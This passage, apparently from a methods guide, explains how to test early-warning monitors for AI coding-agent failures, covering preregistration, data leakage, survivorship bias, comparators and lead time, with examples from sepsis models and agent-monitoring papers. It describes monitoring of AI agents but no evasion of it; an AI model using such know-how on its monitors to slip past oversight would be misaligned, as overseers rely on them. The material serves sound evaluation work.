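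Annotators should not see the alarms, because an engineer who knows that an alarm went off at step 28 may look for trouble just after it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for hospitals, in which reviewers also don't know what later happened to the patient. At each point, they see only the records available by then and judge whether a change in the patient's condition is recognisable yet. The onset is then placed in the interval between the last "no" and the first "yes", and if an alarm falls within that interval, we can't tell whether it came before or after the onset.

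This works well for finding when a problem first became recognisable. But the coding team is looking for the change that broke the code, so its annotators need to know how the run ended. The team can also avoid most judgement calls by saving a copy of the code after every step and rerunning the tests on each copy. The onset is the step after which the affected test fails and never passes again.

### Registering the claim in advance

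Registering a claim means depositing a dated copy of it, with the planned analysis, before looking at the results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) shows why this matters by running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let a suggested number sway an estimate. The versions differed in model, prompt, handling of outliers and other choices. Language models showed strong anchoring in some versions, none in others, and the reverse in others, so a researcher who reported only one version could have reached any of these conclusions.

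Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because people can try many versions and nobody sees the ones they discard. This is a reply to researchers who consider registration pointless for such experiments. A harder objection is that someone could explore first and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they have already tried. They can still lie, but the false answer would be recorded in the registration.

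*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits registration into two stages. Before fitting a model, researchers record the outcome, the inputs, the data, the measures of success and the comparators. Before the final test, they record the finished model, any changes of plan, and whether they have already seen the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form. When asked what they would do if the test went badly, three described steps that would have reused the test data. A form lets readers see when researchers have departed from their plan, but it evidently does not stop them from reusing test data.

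Registration is most useful when it states what result would change the researchers' minds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state what evidence would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that statement publicly or with a credible third party.

### The finished claim

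The coding team can now replace the vague warning with this: "In next month's runs, the repeat alarm will come 1 to 30 steps before the onset of at least half of all serious failures, will go off in no more than 6% of healthy runs, and will catch more failures than the comparator does at the same false-alarm rate." It registers the following details:

| Field | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The run leaves the shared code failing at least one test that it passed before. Two engineers who cannot see the alarms confirm that the agent's change was the cause, and a third settles disagreements. |
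| Observability | The task description and the log up to the current step |
| Identity | The task. No task from last month's records appears in the test. |
| Timing | The team computes the repeat rate after every tool call. The onset is the step after which the broken test never passes again. |
| Unit | One run, in which only the first alarm counts |
| Comparator | A simple statistical model, fitted to last month's runs, that uses the type of task, steps so far, error messages, and whether the agent read the code before editing it |
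| Calibration | 5 of the last 20 calls, a threshold chosen on last month's runs and now fixed |
| Cost | Ten minutes of an engineer's time per alarm |

The team also records the exact model and prompt versions, which runs it will exclude, and every other rule it tried before choosing this one. It records last month's 60% sensitivity as the reason for the claim. That result can't count as a test, because the team had already seen those runs when it wrote the claim.

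The claim fails if the alarm goes off in more than 6% of healthy runs, if the comparator catches at least as many failures as the alarm, or if sensitivity is clearly below 50%. With about 200 failures, chance alone could move the measured sensitivity by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the team registers 43% or lower as a refutation, 57% or higher as support, and anything in between as undecided.

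If there are fewer than 100 failures, the team will report that it had too few to decide. Gao, for example, set a minimum of 40 cases with unsafe behaviour for one test but found only 38. Gao reported that the test had insufficient support instead of adding cases or lowering the minimum.

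## Testing the sign on past records

The coding team has registered a claim about next month's runs, but it can check its alarm sooner with a retrospective test, which uses records whose outcomes the team already knew when it designed the test. Suppose the team still has the logs from five earlier months, with about 50,000 runs and 1,000 serious failures. One script can compute the repeat rate for every run. If the alarm would have gone off before only a tenth of those failures, the team could drop the claim without using any engineer's time on live alarms.

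Retrospective tests are more useful for ruling out a sign than for confirming it. A sign that does badly on old records will rarely do well on new ones, but good results may come from one of several errors that are easy to make when the outcomes are already recorded.

Old records also show how long a later test would take. For hospital scores, Gerry and colleagues recommend testing on at least 100 patients who had the bad outcome, and preferably more than 200. The coding team has 200 failures in a month, but if only one run in 1,000 failed, it would need 20 months to reach that number. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends first plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, to check whether the data are good enough to distinguish a real signal from chance. Distinguishing them could be difficult even in simulated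 systems that met all the assumptions of the theory behind the signal.

### Setting up the test

The team should include every run from the five months, not only the failures. Healthy runs have no onset to count back from, so they are awkward to compare fairly with failures. An alarm has 30 steps to go off before a failure, but hundreds during a long healthy run.

In *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in the records of 3,410 intensive care patients, 283 of whom had an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. From the records of the other 3,127, they drew many random windows, each as long as the horizon, and calculated the share that contained an alarm. The coding team could do the same with 30-step windows.

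Next, the team must rebuild what it could have known at each step. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this at Meta, where AI agents look for the causes of outages. They replay an old outage using the original alert, the saved responses from each tool, and the versions of the model, instructions and settings in use that day. They withhold the post-mortem because it mixes what people saw at the time with what they concluded later. A replay can't recover evidence that nobody saved or reproduce the delays of a live system, so they use replays to compare versions of their agents, not to recreate an outage exactly.

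The team then splits the records by time and by task. It chooses a threshold using the first four months and tests it on the fifth, after removing from the fifth any task that also appears in the first four. A random split would put runs from the same week, with the same model and the same bugs, on both sides. A split by time is closer to how the team will use the sign, applying a threshold chosen on old runs to newer ones. The chosen threshold may not be exactly 5 calls in 20, but the team will learn how much the sign's performance drops from one period to the next.

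Tuning and scoring a warning sign on the same incidents can greatly overstate how well it predicts failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reviews 15 incidents that went unnoticed for a time in Wu's personal-assistant agent, which has hundreds of automatic checks. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. With the checks added afterwards, 13 of the 15 would be at least half blocked. Testing the current checks on these incidents would therefore give a success rate of 87%, but the rate that matters for prediction is that of the earlier checks, which was zero. In 12 of the 15 cases, the earlier checks missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for.

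### Looking only at systems that failed

Engineers usually start from a failure and look back for what came before it, but they can't tell from failing runs alone whether a sign predicts failure. In the month of records that the coding team has already examined, the alarm went off in 160 of 200 failing runs, or 80%. If the agent repeated itself so often that the alarm also went off in 80% of healthy runs (7,840 of 9,800), the chance of failure after an alarm would be 160 in 8,000, or 2%, the same as for a run without an alarm.

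This mistake is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a prosecutor confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a subtler version in research on sudden changes such as the collapse of a coral reef. In theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more like the one before. Experiments on reefs and lakes are difficult, so researchers have often looked for these signs in historical records of collapses.

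Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that nothing was pushing towards a tipping point, and picked out the runs that had collapsed by chance. The supposed warning signs appeared in those runs more often than they should have. To collapse by chance, a run first has to move far from its normal state, and on a graph this can look like a system losing its ability to recover.

A coin can produce the same effect. Suppose a system's health starts at 0, rises by 1 for each head and falls by 1 for each tail, and the system collapses if its health is −2 or lower after four tosses. Of 1,600 such systems, we'd expect 500 to collapse. About 300 of those (60%) will have started with two tails, compared with 400 of all 1,600 (25%). Although the coin is fair throughout, someone who studied only the collapses would find an early decline in most of them and might conclude that the systems had been getting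 weaker. The early losses have some value for forecasting because they brought those systems closer to collapse, but they are not evidence of a growing fault that someone could repair.

Repeated experiments avoid this error because the researcher also keeps the runs that survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honey bee colonies that were infested with mites and eventually collapsed with five treated colonies that survived. The expected warning trends appeared in the temperature records of both groups. AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 across all the indicators, and the best indicator was simply a falling average temperature. Each AUROC rests on only 25 pairs of one collapsed and one surviving colony, so even 0.66 is weak evidence.

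Proverbio and colleagues also chose an alarm threshold for average temperature using the same ten hives, and they call the result exploratory. With daily readings, the alarm went off in three of the five colonies that collapsed and in all five that survived. If they had studied only the collapsed colonies, they would have found that the alarm caught 60% of them and seen none of the false alarms.

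*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show these warning signs and never tip. A report may have missed such false positives if it gives the number of failures that had the sign but not the number of healthy cases that had it.

### Information from the future

A test can also go wrong if the records contain information that nobody had when the prediction would have been made. Suppose the coding team's engineers tag a task as "fragile code" after a run on it fails. A predictor that uses this tag will do very well on old logs, because the tag partly records the outcome. In live use, the tag would still be blank when the team needed a prediction.

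Leaks are often less obvious. A log may store a run's total number of retries, which the system fills in only at the end. A later clean-up may delete error messages from runs that turned out well. The team may also divide each repeat rate by the average over the whole run, including the steps after the failure.

Information from later steps may have leaked into a score if it predicts failure almost as well 50 steps beforehand as 5 steps beforehand, since most real signs get weaker further from the event. Leakage is also possible if nearly all of the score's predictive power comes from a single input. To check directly, the team can cut a log off at step 28, recompute the score, and compare it with the score for step 28 computed from the full log. If the two differ, the full-log score used information from later steps.

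### Choosing the threshold or the sign on the test data

The threshold that performs best on past records partly fits chance patterns in them, so it tends to look better on those records than it will on new ones. If three healthy runs happen to peak at 4 repeated calls in 20, a threshold of 5 looks a little better than it will next month, when similar runs may reach 5 and set off false alarms. The effect is small when a team compares a few thresholds on 200 failures, but it can be large when the team compares many thresholds on only 20 failures.

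Trying many signs and reporting the best one increases the risk of choosing a useless sign. Suppose the team tests 20 unrelated signs, all useless, against a standard that a useless sign meets 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the 20 signs were variants of the same sign, their results would overlap, so the chance would be lower but still well above 5%.

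Readers can check for this by looking at settings close to the chosen one. If an alarm works at 5 repeats in 20 but fails at 4 and at 6, the result is probably luck. A sharp drop in performance on new records also suggests the problem, although a real change in the system can cause that too. The team can avoid this by making every choice on the earlier months, then scoring the fifth month once. If the team looks at the result, adjusts the alarm and scores that month again, the fifth month has become part of the tuning data.

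### Investigating only the flagged cases

People find more problems where they look harder. If the coding team had no automatic tests, its engineers would have to find failures by reading runs. Suppose they read every run with an alarm and found all 160 failures there, but rarely read the others and found only 10 of the 40 failures without an alarm. The records would then show 170 failures, and the share with an alarm would appear to be 94% instead of 80%. The 30 missed failures would count as healthy runs.

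The usual remedy is to inspect a random sample of unflagged runs as well, but this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. A random 500 of the 9,350 runs without an alarm would contain about two failures, too few for a good estimate. Running the same automatic tests on every run, as the team does, is much better. Symptoms of checking only flagged runs include a suspiciously high sensitivity and a rise in the rate of recorded failures as soon as a team switches an alarm on.

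Wu's records have a related gap because they include only incidents that someone noticed and wrote up. People found about 70% of these by reading the agent's output and thinking something looked wrong. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Failures that are still unnoticed are missing from the data, as Wu acknowledges, so a sign could do well on these incidents and still miss the failures that are hardest to see.

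Uneven attention can also distort the sign itself. In the intensive care records that Gadhoumi and colleagues used, staff took a new vital sign every 0.6 hours on average for patients who later had an emergency, and every 1.7 hours for the others. A score that updates with each reading therefore had almost three times as many chances per hour to cross its threshold for the patients who had emergencies. Staff probably measured those patients more often because they were already worried about them. If so, part of the score's apparent success came from the staff's judgment. An AI team would have the same problem if it kept detailed logs only for runs that had already caused concern.

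### What reviews of hospital scores found

These errors are common even in a field with decades of practice. Gerry and colleagues, whose search ran to June 2019, found that only 19 of the 34 studies that developed a hospital score checked whether it had been fitted too closely to its own data. Thirteen of the 19 did this by splitting their records once. Gerry and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the records, because a single split wastes data. Bootstrapping works well for a stable population of patients, but it would mix old and new versions of an agent whose model changes every few months, so a split by time is still worth the lost data for such an agent.

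Many of the tests were also small. Among 84 studies that tested a score on new patients, a quarter had fewer than 35 patients with the bad outcome. If a score catches 60% of 35 such patients, chance alone could move that percentage by about 16 points in either direction. Sixty-three of the 84 studies mentioned missing data, and 36 of those dropped the incomplete records. This would be harmless if readings went missing at random, but staff may skip a measurement because a patient looks well or because they are busy with an emergency. Similarly, the coding team's worst failures may crash the agent before it finishes writing its log.

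In *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020) examined 48 studies published up to February 2019 to find out why earlier reviews disagreed about whether hospital warning scores work. They found that methods varied so much that the results were hard to compare. Some studies counted each patient once, while others counted every set of readings. Researchers who tested a score on a share of the data they had collected used between 25% and 100% of it, and those who used 100% had no separate test data.

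Only three of the 48 studies left out readings taken just before the patient died or went into intensive care. Including those readings makes a score look better, because a patient's vital signs may be very abnormal in the final minutes, when a warning is of little use. Both reviews are more than six years old and don't cover how researchers have tested hospital scores since.

### Two AI tests that state their limits

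*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the model completed 57 of 100 tasks with a clear image and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of it. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the last 15 steps before each failure with an AUROC of 0.972.

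That number is less impressive than it looks because every step in the comparison came from an episode that failed. The probe could tell how close those episodes were to failure, but an operator doesn't know in advance which episodes will fail. When Mahato and Ren set a threshold and ran the probe on episodes with a clear image, it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of those episodes probably failed, so not every warning was false, but a person supervising the robot would still be interrupted several times per task. They had also set the threshold on those same episodes, so the rate on new ones could be higher.

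Mahato and Ren report other weaknesses in their own test. The episodes they used to test the probe started from the same arrangements of objects as the episodes they used to build it. The software that logged errors deleted them from any episode that later succeeded, so the labels depended on how the episode ended. They tried three of the model's 32 layers without a rule for choosing among them, and reported all three results, which ranged from 0.801 to 0.972. When they moved the camera image around instead of covering part of it, the best probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. They conclude that the signal separates the steps in hindsight, and do not claim that it predicts failure in independent episodes.

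Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, tested a much larger number of predictions, 126,466 in total. The framework combines 20 measurements of an agent system into a health score from 0 to 100 and forecasts that score eight hours ahead. Liu checked the forecasts against what followed, but calls this "back-testing, not prospective validation" and warns that the data used for checking may have indirectly influenced the choice of settings.

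The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence, because forecasts made minutes apart cover nearly the same eight hours. The data came from six agents over 15 days, which gives only 45 separate eight-hour periods per agent, or 270 in total. The framework was also forecasting its own score, and a fall in that score may or may not lead to a failure that users would notice. Liu identified only two episodes of degradation in the whole period.

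Liu's best method for predicting whether the score would rise or fall predicted a fall every time. It was right in 76.8% of cases because the score fell in 76.8% of them. Liu compares this accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but always guessing "fall" would have matched it. The alarms built on these forecasts did slightly better than a fixed guess. At the most sensitive threshold, degradation followed 58% of alarms, compared with 53% of all cases in that test. At the strictest threshold, degradation followed 74% of alarms, but the alarms caught only 8.5% of the degradation.

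## Checking that the sign adds to what is already known

A sign can predict failures in new records, with no leaks and no tuning on the test data, and still add nothing to what a team already knows. Suppose the coding agent mostly repeats its tool calls on difficult tasks. The repeat alarm would go off before many failures, but the team could have expected those failures from the task descriptions before the agent started. A sign can also reflect what people already suspect. If an engineer notices trouble and tells the agent to rerun its tests, the reruns may set off an alarm about the problem the engineer noticed.

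### A predictor that never sees the run

Recent papers on predicting agents' failures often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, suspected that part of this success comes from recognising hard tasks. They illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore everything the agent does and give each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

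The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failing run and one successful run. For the AUROC, a pair counts as right if the failing run has the higher score, and a tie counts as half:

| Failing run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
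| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which is high. But two runs of the same task always tie, so the AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5. The predictor's scores show which task is harder, but not which attempts at a task will fail.

Any AUROC splits in the same way:

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the Django example, the overall AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks (or, in some collections, different models), so w was less than 0.0007. If a monitor's ability to tell good attempts at a task from bad ones went from chance to perfect, and nothing else changed, its overall AUROC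 would rise by less than 0.0004.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the two parts separately, using four public collections, with about 164,000 runs in total, in which the same model attempted the same task several times. The largest has 80,036 coding runs by three models. There, a predictor given only the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that used the agent's first five turns reached 0.686 overall and 0.543 within tasks.

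Monitors built by other researchers were no better at this early stage. EarlyEval reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 on the second collection from the task alone, before the agent had done anything. Over the next five steps, its AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.45 and 0.52. Linear probes on the activations of two other models averaged about 0.51. Overall, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the early monitors at 0.50 to 0.55 for telling apart attempts at the same task.

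Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, had found the same pattern a month earlier in models that reason through maths problems. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether the answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare. The score across problems also fell almost to chance by the sixteenth token. This fits a probe that picks up traces of the question, which fade as the model writes. A fall would be surprising if the probe were picking up how the attempt was going, because later tokens give it more evidence of that.

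Runs do contain some information about their outcomes, but it tends to appear late. In the largest collection, the AUROC within tasks rose to 0.653 by the twentieth turn. The amount of information also depends on the model. In a collection of runs from 17 models, this AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Bulut found three problems on which the failures could be recognised from the first tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered without reasoning first. Signs in the first few steps are probably of little use to a team with a strong agent.

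How run length relates to failure depends on what researchers hold fixed. Failed coding runs tend to be longer than successful ones, so *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) suggests stopping runs early to save computation. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that failed runs tended to be shorter in comparisons of agents on the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the agent and the task fixed, length over the first ten turns predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The same measure predicted failure better than their activation probes when they compared runs across tasks.

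Few teams have ten past attempts at every task, so the 0.945 is an unfair standard for a monitor on new work. On the largest collection, a predictor that used only the request text and the code repository's name reached 0.598, well below the 0.686 from watching five turns, so watching the run did add information, though mostly about the task. On the second collection, watching up to twenty turns gave at most 0.672. That beats a text-based predictor (0.616) but not the 0.72 that EarlyEval reached before the agent acted, so whether the monitor appears to add anything depends on which predictor it is compared with.

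### What a difficulty signal is good for

A team that knows a task is hard can give it to a stronger model, have a person do it, or review the result more carefully. Knowing this helps much less in deciding whether to stop an attempt and start again, because the task will be just as hard on the next attempt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested both uses by replaying recorded runs with a fixed number of tokens and counting the tasks solved. With 500 tasks and two million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often, relative to the tokens they required, solved about 167. A policy that knew the true success rates in advance solved 173. The replay took each task's average token use from the complete records, which a team starting new work would not have. Relying on another model's success rates can also reduce the number of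 tasks solved. On another collection, it solved 46.1 tasks, compared with 52.5 when no prior information was used.

Stopping runs when a monitor predicted failure did not help. On 250 tasks, adding a monitor to the difficulty-based policy lowered the average number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which could easily be chance. The researchers then simulated monitors of varying quality to find how good one would need to be. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The real early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

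Those thresholds are for saving tokens. In that setting, a mistaken stop discards a run that would have succeeded. The coding team wants to prevent damage to shared code, and its alarm takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and doesn't have to end the run. The team could therefore benefit from a less accurate monitor, though not from one that is close to guessing.

### Signs that echo people's suspicions

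Hospitals have run into the second problem when predicting sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name this as a possible reason for the model's poor results in outside tests.

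Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score on a sepsis prediction model, and the score crosses the alarm threshold at 9:20. At 10:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test on past records would credit the model with 40 minutes of warning, although the doctor was already treating the patient when the alarm went off. Yang and colleagues point out that this differs from a leak of future information. The order was in the record at 9:20, so a check for leaks would find nothing wrong.

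Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took four kinds of order as evidence that staff already suspected it: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The model's performance depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

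| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the base rate, so patients with an alarm were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients overall. The AUROC was 0.53 when counting only predictions made before a blood culture was ordered, and 0.61 when counting only those made before fluids were ordered. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the lower AUROC before culture orders fits the explanation that the model's predictions followed their judgement.

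But cutting the record at the first order also gives the model less data, which explains some of the fall. The shortened record has a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparator from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Earlier and thinner records may therefore account for much of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians' actions for the rest.

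The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, has done better on this test. Dutta and colleagues repeated their evaluation after removing predictions that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC did not fall when sepsis was defined by Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and it fell only slightly when SEP-1 was used. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis.

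The result offers limited reassurance for Sepsis-3, because Dutta and colleagues placed its onset at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so their main analysis already stopped at about the point where the new cut fell. A lactate order does not set that onset, and when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure that averages PPV over all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure depends on how common sepsis is among the patients counted, and the cut may have changed which patients those were. Yang and colleagues warn that a cut at the first order can change the patients, the base rate and the time left before the outcome, so the difference in scores does not isolate the contribution of clinicians' judgement.

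Wong and colleagues found that the second version's AUROC at four other health systems was only slightly lower for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (0.80 to 0.90) than for predictions made before sepsis (0.82 to 0.92). When only antibiotic orders counted, it did not fall at two of the four. Staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders, so an alert that came before an order did not necessarily come before staff suspected sepsis on their own. The results are still decent evidence that the second version adds to what doctors already suspect.

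### Measuring what the repeat alarm adds

The coding team's alarm may partly track the type of task. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted how often an agent repeated a tool call with identical arguments. One model, planning step by step, did this in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, it did so in 66.9% of tasks when the search tool returned only its top result. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run went on to succeed. Repetition may therefore reflect an awkward tool or the agent's usual behavior more than a run that is likely to fail.

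The team should compare the alarm with the strongest simple predictor available at the same moment. It can start with the type of task and the number of steps so far. Using the run's final length, or a checkpoint such as "a quarter of the way through", would leak information that nobody has until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at such a checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run.

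Suppose the team fits this comparator to the first four months of its old logs and tests it on the fifth, which again has 200 failures and 9,800 healthy runs. The alarm again comes before 120 failures and goes off in 490 healthy runs. The team sets the comparator's threshold so that it also flags 490 healthy runs, then counts the failures that each one precedes:

| | Comparator warns | Comparator does not | Total |
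|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm warns | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Alarm does not | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

Task type and run length alone give warning of 104 failures, or 52%. The alarm's 60% now looks much less impressive, with a lead of only 16 failures. The uncertainty in that lead comes from the failures that only one of the two caught. If b is the number that only the alarm caught, c the number that only the comparator caught, and n the total, an approximate 95% interval is:

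(b − c) ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n)

This gives 16 ± 15.5, so the true lead could be from almost nothing to about 31 failures in 200. If several runs attempt the same task, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should be wider, which the team can account for by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. The comparator in the team's registered claim also uses error messages and whether the agent read the code before editing it, so it may well catch more than 104 failures and eliminate the lead.

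A sign that fails to beat the comparator can still add to it, because the two may catch different failures. The team checks this by refitting the comparator with the repeat rate as an extra input. Suppose that, at the same number of false alarms, the combined model catches 36 failures that the comparator missed and misses 10 that the comparator caught. The net gain is 26 failures, with an interval of about 13 to 39, which is good evidence that the repeat rate adds to the comparator.

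Published gains tend to be smaller than the headline scores suggest. In the collection of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predicting from past attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894, and adding everything in the current run raised it to 0.923. Someone who reported only the 0.923 could easily credit the monitor with all of it. Bulut registered a test of whether signals from the first 512 tokens improve on a predictor that uses only the question and the model's identity. The AUROC rose by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167. This interval is too wide to tell a useless signal from a moderately useful one, and Bulut reports that no gain was detected, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

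The team also has to compare runs that had an alarm with similar runs that didn't. If the alarm goes off at step 28 of a database migration, the team should compare that run with other migrations that were still running at step 28 without an alarm, over the same 30-step horizon. Suppose 20% of the first group fail within that time and 8% of the second. Failure is then 2.5 times as likely after an alarm. The ninefold increase the team calculated earlier came from comparing runs that had an alarm with all runs, including thousands of easy ones.

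Repeated attempts would make the comparison even stricter. The team could run some tasks ten times each, on separate copies of the code, and check whether the attempts with early alarms are the ones that fail. Only tasks with both successes and failures are useful. If a task fails with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. With ten attempts, that chance is 18% for a task that fails 2% of the time and 94% for one that fails 25% of the time. The team should therefore choose hard tasks and accept that the result may not hold for easy ones.

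To test whether the alarm is picking up the engineers' own concern, the team can cut off every run at the first message from a person and count only the alarms before it. If the alarm performs much worse, the team should cut the comparator's records at the same point and measure how much its performance drops. A similar drop in both would suggest that the shorter records caused it. If the alarm's performance drops much more, the alarm was probably relying on what the engineers did once they were worried.

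## Measuring how early the warning comes

A sign can beat the comparator and still come too late for anyone to use. To check for this, the coding team needs to calculate the lead time (onset minus first alarm) for each failure its alarm catches, then subtract the time it needs to respond. The result is the usable lead time. Researchers may count in steps, tokens or, for hospital scores, hours, but the lead time and the response time have to be in the same unit.

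### Ten failing runs

Suppose the team examines ten failing runs. Each step takes the agent about 30 seconds, and an engineer needs ten minutes to review an alarm. If the agent keeps working during the review, it will take about 20 more steps before the engineer finishes.

| Run | First alarm | Onset | Lead time | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 40 | 12 | −8 |
| 2 | 61 | 64 | 3 | −17 |
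| 3 | 33 | 58 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 7 | −13 |
| 5 | 45 | 46 | 1 | −19 |
| 6 | 22 | 41 | 19 | −1 |
| 7 | 52 | 47 | −5 | −25 |
| 8 | 75 | 54 | −21 | −41 |
| 9 | None | 12 | n/a | n/a |
| 10 | None | 70 | n/a | n/a |

The alarm came before six of the ten failures, so its sensitivity is 60%, as in the full month of records. But the engineer would have finished the review before the damage began only in run 3. If software paused the agent at every alarm, the response would take almost no steps and the team could act in time in all six runs. The software would also pause the 490 healthy runs that raise an alarm each month.

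A single average omits most of this information. The median lead time is 5 steps over the eight runs with an alarm, or 9.5 steps over the six with an early alarm. Neither figure includes runs 9 and 10, which failed without an alarm and so have no lead time. Missing failures can therefore increase an alarm's median lead time. If this alarm had gone off only in runs 3 and 6, its median lead time would have been 22 steps and its sensitivity 20%.

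It is more informative to report the share of all failures that had at least a given amount of warning. Here that share is 60% for at least 1 step, 40% for at least 5, 30% for at least 10 and 10% for at least 20. Missed failures lower the share at every warning length, and each team can use the figure that matches its own response time.

### Alarms that are early by chance

Some alarms come before a failure by luck. Suppose healthy runs last 100 steps and the team's alarm goes off in 5% of them. An alarm that goes off at random, with a probability of about 0.05% at each step, would go off in the same share of healthy runs.

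Suppose that every failing run has its onset at step 40 and ends at step 65. When the random alarm goes off in such a run, it is about equally likely to do so at any step. Since 39 of the 65 steps come before the onset, it would be early in about 60% of the failing runs it flagged. The team's real alarm was early in 120 of the 160 failing runs it flagged, or 75%, which is not much better.

The two alarms differ in how many failures they catch. The random alarm would come before the onset in only about 2% of all failing runs, compared with 60% for the real one. So the team should calculate the share of failures caught and the share caught early for random alarms with the same false-alarm rate, and compare both with the real alarm's results.

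### PREWARN and repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues turned these ideas into a protocol, PREWARN, for any failure with a marked onset. It has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on separate validation data, at the lowest value that keeps one kind of error within a chosen limit. For their main results, they let at most 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor on new responses with that threshold, and record the first token at which it raises an alarm.
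3. Compare that token with the onset, and score sorting, detection and warning separately.

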